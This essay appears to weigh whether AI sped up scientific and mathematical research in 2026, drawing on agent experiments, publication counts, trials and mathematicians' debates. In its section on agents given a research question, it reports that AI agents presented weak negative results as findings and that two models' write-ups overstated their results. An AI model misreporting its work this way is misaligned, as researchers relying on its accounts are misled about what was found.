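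The scientists kept the substance of 94% of the sentences in Gemini's draft of the full report, but 58% of the sentences in the final version had no counterpart in that draft. Publishing the draft without their corrections would have been faster but misleading. Gemini had claimed full scientific consensus that the circulation was weakening, which the scientists contradicted. They also lowered the confidence that humans had caused the weakening from medium to low.

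Even with these reservations, a twofold gain seems plausible for this kind of work. The experiment is less informative about 2026, since it used the Gemini models of late 2025 and ended before Weil made his forecast.

### Agents given a research question

Research on AI itself should be among the easiest kinds to speed up, because its experiments are computer programs and don't require waiting for cells to grow. There are signs that it did speed up inside the AI companies. METR (2026) found that agents there completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to verify. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August. OpenAI researchers also had more computing power by then, so the increase can't be attributed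 to AI alone, and more experiments don't necessarily produce more findings.

Kwa estimates that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers by the second quarter, assuming each line of AI code is worth as much as a line written before 2025. He acknowledges that this assumption is generous.

Two tests in 2026 examined whether agents could do research by themselves. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) worked with two groups of researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made them public. One paper was about the personas that LLMs adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from a model's usual data. Agents received the same research questions, six days, $3,000 for the use of Claude Opus 4.8, and separate funds for experiments. The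 human authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

Both papers failed clearly, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did the engineering without help, running hundreds of experiments and repairing nearly everything that broke. That surprised the project's collaborators, most of whom had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents' first hypotheses were also similar to those the human researchers had first considered.

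The agents misjudged what the evidence meant. One planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but chose a method after five. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas after small tests that could not have shown whether the ideas worked, then presented weak negative results as findings. When AI reviewers criticized the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the experiments, and they finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same faults.

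Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. They might also have preferred their own approach. But the scores were low enough that a little bias would not have changed the verdict.

In October, Epoch AI ran a narrower test. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent an LLM training method as good as a recent human one that the models had never seen. In the human method, called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents spent thousands of dollars on experiments. The best result, from GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, while Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated the results. Newer models did better, but they had already seen the human method, so the comparison was no longer fair.

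In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six newer models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organization expects of an employee.

None of these tests directly measures the pace of research, because an agent that fails to complete a project alone can still save a researcher a lot of time. They do show which parts of a project still need a person. Agents had greatly sped up engineering but had barely sped up choosing a direction and knowing when to abandon it, and by Amdahl's law those slower parts limit how much faster the whole project can go. AI's work on mathematical proofs is different because people can usually tell when a proof has failed, but often can't tell when an experiment was poorly chosen.

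### More papers, with little sign of better ones

A large acceleration in science should leave some trace in the literature, although counting papers can't settle whether science sped up. In *Where is the acceleration of science?*, Brand (2026) looked for such a trace in about 20 years of arXiv records and the full text of some 70,000 papers. Brand published the analysis in June, so it mostly covers the years before Weil's forecast.

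The number of papers on AI had more than quadrupled in recent years, but most other large fields had grown only slightly faster than before. Authors who were already posting papers before 2020 appeared on more papers each year. But output per author was nearly flat when Brand divided the credit for each paper among its co-authors, so much of the apparent gain came from larger teams. Papers also did not contain noticeably more figures, tables or theorems.

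Brand also had GPT-5.4 look for mistakes in 4,800 mathematical proofs. The error rate appeared to be slightly higher in 2025 than in earlier years, and some of the mistakes were simple algebra. The rate should have fallen if mathematicians had been using AI to check their work, so the finding suggests that many weren't yet doing so, though nobody confirmed each error by hand.

The number of papers grew much faster in at least one field in 2026. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) reports that new combinatorics papers on arXiv rose from 377 in January to 743 in July. The monthly average in 2025 was 368. Combinatorics includes many of the Erdős problems, so AI probably contributed to the increase. It is unclear how many of the extra papers are worth reading, given the flood of poor submissions to the SODA conference.

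Bao and colleagues found a possible sign of declining quality in medicine and social science. They examined nearly 39 million papers from 2010 to 2025 and measured the share whose abstracts contained no null result. That share had been falling, perhaps because of efforts to make research more reliable, but it rose after the release of ChatGPT. If scientists are reporting fewer failures, their colleagues will waste time repeating them. The timing is consistent with an effect of LLMs but doesn't prove one, and the data end before 2026.

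Retractions are of little use for judging a single year. Journals often take years to retract a bad paper, so even if AI had caused many errors in 2026, most would still be in the literature.

Peer review was unreliable before the extra papers arrived. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in 2014 and 2021 in which NeurIPS sent the same submissions to two separate committees. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process. A reviewer with twice as many papers to read is unlikely to do better, so acceptance by a conference or journal became, if anything, a less reliable sign that a result was sound.

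### Where discovery sped up

In August, METR looked more directly at whether discoveries had started coming faster around January 2026. AI agents gathered records of software vulnerabilities, mathematical problems and improvements to algorithms, and METR's researchers checked what they could.

| Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities in cURL, a tool for transferring data | 9 | 36 by 24 June |
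| Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic | 6 | 39 by 5 August |
| Vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser | 210 | 342 by 4 August |
| New combinatorics papers on arXiv, per month | 368 (average) | 743 (July) |

The clearest rise was in the number of software vulnerabilities found. AI found at least 18 of the 39 in OpenSSL. The increase was generally smaller for the most serious flaws, and the number that attackers are known to have exploited grew much less. Finding these bugs is impressive, but it is more software engineering than science, so it is weak evidence for Weil's forecast.

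METR was more cautious about mathematics. By August, AI had helped solve three problems from well-known lists, including the Jacobian conjecture, and METR called this weak evidence of acceleration. The evidence is much stronger now because AI solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis, between September and November. Mathematicians had solved only one in the previous 26 years.

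METR followed seven long-running efforts to make algorithms more efficient, including work on the chess program Stockfish, faster training of a small language model and the theoretical limit on how quickly a computer can multiply large matrices. Surprisingly, none showed a clear acceleration, although LLMs had contributed to some of the records.

This is hard to explain by validation alone. A computer can measure how fast a program runs or how well it plays chess, so easy checking should have helped here as much as it did in mathematics. METR suggests that people may have spent far more money on searching for vulnerabilities, that LLMs may be better at some kinds of problem, or that companies may be keeping their best algorithms secret. The last explanation is plausible for AI research, where a more efficient training method is very valuable, but less so for chess.

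METR had no comparable measure for most of physics, chemistry or biology. Scientists in those fields judge one another's work by its importance, which no single number measures. The lack of visible acceleration there is therefore weak evidence that none occurred.

### What a controlled trial would need

A randomized trial could answer the question much better, and METR's trials of programmers are a starting point for designing one. Scientists would write down their research questions in advance, so that access to AI couldn't lead them to pick easier ones, and would then be allowed to use AI on a randomly chosen subset.

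Finding a comparison group would be difficult. So many programmers refused to work without AI in METR's second trial that its results became unreliable, and METR decided to change the design. Many scientists would presumably refuse too. One solution is to give half the participating labs a better AI system immediately and the other half the same system a year later. Scientists might agree to this, although it would measure the benefit of better AI rather than of AI as a whole.

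The trial would also need experts to judge the results without knowing which labs had used the better system, and other scientists to repeat some of the experiments. Recording the time spent on each task is no longer enough, because many people now have agents working on several tasks at once (METR, 2026). It would be better to give every lab the same period and count the sound results at the end.

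It would also be hard to run a large enough trial. If about two thirds of similar projects take between half and twice the typical time, a trial would need about 150 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% saving in time. METR could collect 246 tasks from 16 programmers because the tasks were small, whereas a biology lab may complete one or two projects a year.

No trial like this had reported results by early December 2026. The closest is a pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November. Participants had eight working hours to make a program for fine-tuning an AI model (giving an existing model further training) run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, making them 1.8 times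 as fast.

This is a large effect from replacing one model with another, and the random assignment makes it more believable than a survey result. But everyone in the pilot worked with AI, and the task was an engineering problem that a computer could score, so the result is weak evidence of how long a chemist takes to discover something. The randomized experiment with Claude Code that Anthropic planned for quantitative social scientists should be closer to ordinary research, at least for people who work mainly with data.

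### Applying the pace test

The lower bar for the pace test was a well-run study in which AI saved researchers about a fifth of their time without making the work worse. No such study exists for science as a whole or for mathematics. In mathematics, one is arguably unnecessary, because the rate at which famous problems were solved in the autumn is hard to explain unless research really sped up. That speedup came mostly from AI companies, so it doesn't show how much faster a typical mathematician was working.

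The stricter test requires that researchers without AI be visibly worse off. Martínez-Zoroa fits this description because OpenAI beat him to the Navier–Stokes solution, but few of his colleagues were competing with 10,000 AI agents. There is no good evidence that biologists or chemists who avoided LLMs in 2026 lost ground to those who used them.

The evidence therefore partly supports the forecast that research would go faster in mathematics, but the forecast remains unproven in other fields. A 10 or 20% speedup in biology would be very valuable, but none of the data available in December 2026 could have detected it, though a doubling would have been easier to detect.

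## How scientists and commentators judged the comparison with coding

The other scientists MIT Technology Review asked about LLMs for its January article disagreed with one another. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, thought LLMs were already essential. Robert Scherrer, a physicist at Vanderbilt University, said one had solved a problem that he and a graduate student had been stuck on for months. He suspected that all scientists would soon use LLMs if the models kept improving. Nikita Zhivotovskiy, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, expected LLMs to be useful tools and thought anyone who went without them would be at a disadvantage in the long term, but did not expect them to make novel discoveries any time soon. Andy Cooper, a chemist at the University of Liverpool, had not found that LLMs were fundamentally changing how science is done.

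Scherrer was roughly right if trying an LLM counts as using one. More than 80% of the 1,260 social scientists Anthropic surveyed in February and March had tried chatbots in their research, according to PolicyViz's *Many Researchers Use AI. Most Want Their Professional Associations to Help* (2026). But only 20% had adopted coding agents, and about a third of the American faculty in the CSTEPS survey used no generative AI. These figures make it hard to agree with Unutmaz that LLMs were already essential, at least for scientists in general.

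Zhivotovskiy was wrong about discoveries, at least in mathematics. Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?* dates the turning point to around the middle of May, less than four months after the interview. Martin Hairer, a winner of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, was also skeptical. In February he called the subject "quite 'safe'" because he had seen no plausible example of an LLM producing a genuinely new idea. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, agreed with him but warned that this could change quickly. In September Hairer signed a declaration that LLMs could solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics.

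Cooper's view has held up best, at least in his own field of chemistry. By October Weil was saying something similar.

### Weil's own verdict

Nobody seems to have explicitly judged Weil's forecast by early December 2026. The closest thing to a verdict came from Weil himself on 22 October, when he launched Warp Sciences with $215 million from investors. The company works on one step in drug development. After researchers find a promising molecule, chemists often make hundreds or thousands of versions of it to find one that works better and has fewer side effects. Drugmakers have long paid Chinese companies to do this, and Warp wants to do it in an automated American laboratory (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI science head Kevin Weil launches Warp Sciences with $215M*).

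Weil said the best AI models were "not yet changing the world" in drug chemistry the way they were in software engineering and mathematics. He said this was because drug chemistry depends much more on experiments, and "the models need to see that data."

Nine months into the forecast, Weil thought the comparison with software held for mathematics but not for drug chemistry. He was talking about a single step in drug development, and he didn't withdraw the forecast. But his explanation would apply to most laboratory science, and it fits what he conceded in January about laboratories becoming the bottleneck.

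Weil's new company, Warp, sells a remedy for the problem he described. It employs about 20 people and already owns AI chips and robotic arms. Its chemists will wear cameras and pressure-measuring gloves during experiments to collect training data for the company's own models. The gloves might capture some of the unwritten skill that LLMs can't learn from text. Investors would have had much less reason to fund Warp if ordinary LLMs had already transformed drug chemistry, so Weil had a commercial interest in saying that they hadn't. In January, he'd also had a commercial interest in saying that science was about to change. His October remark is more believable than most sales pitches because laboratory evidence supports it.

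Weil sounded bolder about discovery in June than he had in January, when he told MIT Technology Review that the models were "really at the frontier of human abilities," as The Decoder reported. In *AI Is Crossing the Frontier of Human Knowledge*, a June conversation for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Weil (2026) explained why models had begun to solve problems beyond what anybody knew. The conversation took place about five weeks after OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture. Its summary still describes the effect on fields "ranging from mathematics to medicine" as a possibility.

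### Scientists as directors and reviewers

Some commentators thought science was following the same course as programming. Reece (2026) made the comparison in *AI-assisted science* after spending an hour reading about OpenAI's latest discoveries. "Just like in software engineering," he wrote, scientists would become curators who ask the right questions, guide the research and help make sense of the results. Reece, who writes software, said he didn't pretend to understand the discoveries, but he was struck by how OpenAI had published them. The company called its manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to organize groups to understand them.

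Najib Idrissi, a mathematician at Université Paris Cité, already works much as Reece describes. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) says he asks LLMs to find references, write code, look for counterexamples and prove things. He sees no good reason to let a machine prove a lemma but forbid it from proving the main theorem. He has also returned to years of notes on ideas he had saved for later.

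Idrissi's method shows that the parallel with programming is weaker when it comes to checking results. A programmer can run an agent's code against a set of tests. Idrissi instead asks two or three other models to find errors in a promising argument, then reads it critically himself. He doesn't treat agreement among the models as proof, because they tend to make related mistakes. A formal proof in Lean would be closer to a programmer's tests, but most mathematicians don't use Lean for their everyday work.

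A British body, the Academy for the Mathematical Sciences, expects a similar division of labor. Its October report predicts that AI will do more of the technical work while people find promising questions, provide key ideas and judge whether the results are reliable. Tao (2026) quotes the report at length in *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*. People may not keep all of these tasks, since models have already supplied the key ideas for the unit distance and Navier–Stokes results.

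Directing and reviewing can also feel very different depending on who does it. One young mathematician said several professors had handed over AI-generated proofs to check. They meant no harm, but the mathematician found it insulting to go from collaborator to "machine checker."

The economist Noah Smith made a broader case for optimism without relying on the comparison with coding. In *A golden age of science is coming*, Smith (2026) argues that science has been short of researchers. A country can train more of them, but the most able people tend to go into research first, so average ability falls as the number grows. Smith cites an estimate by Ekerdt and Wu that this effect has lowered the average ability of American researchers by 37% to 53%. New scientists also spend years learning what is already known in their field, and they may be past their most original years by the time they reach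 the frontier. An AI agent learns the literature quickly, and anyone with enough chips can run more copies of it, each on a different question.

Smith's argument depends on agents being able to work as autonomous researchers. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could do the engineering but couldn't judge what their results meant, so a thousand copies might have produced a thousand weak papers. Adding researchers also helps less when validation is the slow part. Smith calls the year's results in medicine and physics "very minor, preliminary efforts" and expects the golden age over the next few decades, so he could be right about that even if Weil was wrong about 2026.

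### Whether mathematics is like software at all

Mathematicians had a more basic objection to the comparison with coding. They argued that a working program gives the customer what they wanted, while a proof may deliver only part of what mathematics is for, because other mathematicians also want to know why the theorem is true.

*The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) set out this view in April, before the year's most famous results. Bessis took his motto from the mathematician Bill Thurston: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." As an example, he described how he thought of his own best theorem just before a conference talk, announced it on his last slide and never wrote out the proof. He hoped somebody else would develop it into a theory. But because he had already claimed the result, nobody else could get credit for proving it,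 so nobody had a reason to write it up. An AI company that announces hundreds of theorems at once could have the same effect on a much larger scale.

In June, 16 researchers published the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics. They had worked on it for eight months after a workshop in Leiden, the Netherlands, and the International Mathematical Union endorsed it, according to *Mathematicians warn of AI threats to profession as industry encroaches*. The declaration makes recommendations to mathematicians, their organizations and governments, and asks companies to meet the standards expected of academic research. Harris (2026), who helped write it, says in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* that the primary goal of mathematics is to expand human understanding, and that industry publicity distorts this goal.

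The declaration tells policymakers, "Don't believe the hype," because AI companies have a strong commercial incentive to overstate what their products can do, as The Next Web reported. The warning soon looked wrong about mathematical ability, because OpenAI solved a Millennium problem three months later. The declaration's concern about secrecy proved much better founded, since many of the biggest results of 2026 came from models that outsiders could not use. Jim Portegies, a mathematician at Eindhoven University of Technology, told Scientific American that Google DeepMind had taken more than a year to publish the methods behind AlphaProof, a system that solved three hard competition problems in 2024.

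### The Fields medalists' declaration

On 11 September, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, Tao (2026) published the best-known statement of the objection in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The statement, a declaration by 25 Fields medalists including Tao, had more than 7,200 signatures within five days.

The medalists accept that AI can solve major problems. They describe famous problems as "landmarks and lighthouses" by which mathematicians measure how well they understand a subject. In the past, anyone who solved one almost had to find new ideas on the way. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified those ideas until, ideally, a graduate student could learn them from a textbook. So a solution was a reliable sign of progress, but only "a tool and proxy" for understanding. If an AI company solves a problem and moves on, mathematicians can be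 left understanding the subject no better than before.

They also worry about training, because advisors often give students problems mainly to develop their skills, and a machine that produces the answer defeats that purpose. The declaration criticizes companies for announcing solutions in a rush, without a proper explanation or credit to earlier work. It doesn't call for a ban, and it says that AI could enhance and accelerate genuine mathematical study.

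The medalists' complaint counts against Weil's forecast as he worded it, even though the results it concerns went far beyond his prediction. He promised scientists an increase in "the quality and pace of your thinking," and a mathematician who receives a correct proof that nobody understands has saved time but hasn't necessarily thought any better.

However, mathematics and software differ less than the objection suggests. Programmers also have to understand code to maintain it, and an agent can leave them with a working program that nobody dares to change. Mathematicians, for their part, often rely on theorems whose proofs they have never studied. The objection is also weaker outside pure mathematics, because patients would welcome a safe drug that cured their disease even if nobody knew how it worked.

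### Mathematicians who disagreed

András Juhász, a mathematician at the University of Oxford, thinks the purpose of mathematics is to increase what the public knows and understands, whoever or whatever makes the discoveries. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he asks readers to imagine cancer researchers who could find a cure within weeks with AI but refuse because they value the understanding they would gain from doing the experiments themselves. He also imagines a coachman who sees the first cars and argues that the real goal of travel is to enjoy the scenery.

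Juhász then argues that keeping AI away from a famous problem delays any benefit the public would get from a solution. If there would be no benefit, he adds, it is hard to explain why anyone pays mathematicians to work on the problem. He thinks these problems matter, partly because mathematics that once looked abstract is now used in cancer detection.

This is a strong argument against reserving certain problems for humans, but the medalists' declaration doesn't propose that. Juhász also assumes that the AI produces a proof people can read and check, then study and generalize. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which came out four weeks after his essay, doesn't yet meet that condition, because its central part still has no readable explanation.

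He is more persuasive about what mathematicians used to reward. Solving a famous old problem was the high point of a career, and many people treated theories as a means to that end. The idea that problems are merely proxies became so popular only after AI became good at solving them. Levent Doğan, a postdoc in Munich, makes the same criticism in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He argues that universities spent decades judging people by their lists of publications, so it would be strange to blame machines for becoming very efficient at producing publications.

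In the same post, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicts that the medalists' objections "will not age well." He points out that mathematicians already use the classification of finite simple groups, a huge 20th-century theorem whose proof is too long for any one person to absorb. Nguyen's employer competes to solve these problems, but his example is a good one. It is also a reason for caution, because specialists spent decades organizing that proof and could explain its parts to one another, while so far nobody can explain the hard part of the Riemann proof.

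Frank Calegari, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, partly agrees with both sides. He found OpenAI's October papers "atrociously written" and some of them wrong, but also full of tremendous ideas. The papers barely touched the main questions of the Langlands program, a vast set of conjectures linking number theory to other fields. In *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, Calegari (2026) argues that number theory would not be finished even if AI had answered all of these questions, just as the periodic table didn't finish chemistry. He would rather mathematicians change how they hire, publish and train students, since they control those things and have little influence over AI companies.

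Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, proposes a change to academic credit in *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026). If proofs no longer show that somebody understands a subject, a new "motivated explanation" should earn the kind of credit that a new proof used to earn. This would at least give someone a reason to write up a theorem that a machine had already proved.

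Tristan Buckmaster instead compared the Navier–Stokes episode to chess, calling it a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment," after the computer that beat the world champion in 1997. In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) considered whether AI might "solve" mathematics, as people say it has solved chess and Go. The chess comparison suggests a different future from the coding one. Programmers use AI to produce more software, whereas chess players still compete with one another at a game that machines play better. Mathematics in 2026 had some of both, because mathematicians could use LLMs in their work but could also lose a race to one. Weil's comparison with coding describes only the use of LLMs as tools.

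### Whether science will need more people or fewer

Commentators who agreed that AI could solve hard problems drew opposite conclusions about how many scientists the world would need. Lemire's (2026) comparison in *AI is to academic research what the tractor was to farming* suggests smaller teams, because tractors let farms grow more food with far fewer workers.

Amit Sahai, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, argued for the opposite in *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians* (2026), a guest post on Tao's blog. He imagined an AI designing a one-terawatt fusion power plant based on principles nobody has thought of before. The AI might prove that the plant is safe, but the proof would concern a mathematical model of the plant, so people would have to ask whether the model was accurate and what the experiments behind it had shown. Engineers couldn't rely on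 experience, because no similar plant would exist. Sahai would want communities of people to understand the design before anybody built it.

One reply to Sahai is that AI could answer those questions too and decide whether to build the plant. He calls this a serious position, but one that would leave people living with enormous decisions whose reasons no human community understands. Another reply is that AI will make each mathematician so productive that a few could do all the work. He answers that understanding something deeply takes a person time, however good the tools are. He suggests giving many research groups a term or a year each to study one set of AI ideas, with AI's help.

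Sahai makes a good case that the world would benefit from more mathematicians, but that doesn't mean anyone will pay for them. Loh (2026), in *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?*, is even more optimistic and expects a shortage of people in every industry. Graduate students about to look for jobs were much less confident.

### What early-career mathematicians feared

Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, who are graduate students and postdocs, collected the best evidence of how younger mathematicians felt. Their survey was open from 17 September to 8 October, and 268 people answered, about 85% of them graduate students and the rest postdocs. They came from nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* reports that 69.9% of the 266 who answered the question said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over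 the last couple of months.

The 70% would include somebody whose chance of staying fell from 95% to 90% as well as somebody who had just decided to quit, so it isn't the share who plan to leave. The organizers, who describe the results as an informal temperature check, distributed the survey through department email lists and word of mouth, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. But nearly everyone replied before OpenAI's October release, and hundreds more solved problems are very unlikely to have made them less worried.

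The written answers contain some of the most direct evidence on whether people without AI were falling behind. One doctoral student avoided AI to learn to solve problems unaided, and saw that many students who used it had more publications. Another respondent would have preferred never to use AI but felt pressure to keep up. A third said that proving a lemma could now take an hour instead of a few days. But one person found that AI often invented programming commands, and that checking its output took longer than the time it saved. These are individual accounts, and more publications don't necessarily mean better mathematics. Still, they are what one would expect if Weil and Zhivotovskiy were right that people without AI were at a disadvantage.

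Young scientists and young programmers had similar reasons to worry about AI. *Do early career researchers consider AI as an opportunity or a threat?* (2026), based on conversations with more than 60 researchers in six countries, mentions widespread speculation that AI would hit entry-level jobs hardest. Beginners in both professions learn from small tasks that an experienced person could do quickly, and AI can now do many of those tasks. One respondent's first paper came from a tedious calculation that an older student had passed on. AI could probably do that calculation today, but the respondent learned a lot from it, gained a mentor, and wants professors to keep giving students such projects. Another worried that a university might choose $2,000 worth of AI use over a $40,000 postdoc, much as a software company might choose an AI agent over a junior programmer.

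Mathematicians also have a problem that most programmers don't, which is that they usually get credit only for proving something first. A company will pay somebody to fix its software even if another company has fixed a similar bug. Several respondents had become afraid to discuss unfinished work. One had avoided at least two projects for fear that AI would solve the problem after they had spent months on it. The same respondent's work on one project had stalled for several weeks because a closely related AI-generated paper was so unclear that even its human authors couldn't explain much of it.

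Older mathematicians often sounded calmer. In *The Future of Mathematics*, Avigad (2026) found the responses on mathematics blogs "generally positive and encouraging." The survey's organizers point out that the most prominent people in the debate have secure jobs. Buckmaster, who has a secure job, thinks senior mathematicians now have a duty to protect young people's ideas and recognize their contributions (Buckmaster, 2026, *Mathematics is a subject for the young*).

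One respondent, whose research consists largely of writing code, could compare the two professions from experience. They estimated that AI had made them dozens or hundreds of times more efficient at coding, and they could now test an idea quickly. But the AI often wrote far more code than the task needed, too much for them to review, and made decisions they hadn't thought about. They found the loss of control depressing at times, and said they felt motivated and demotivated at once.
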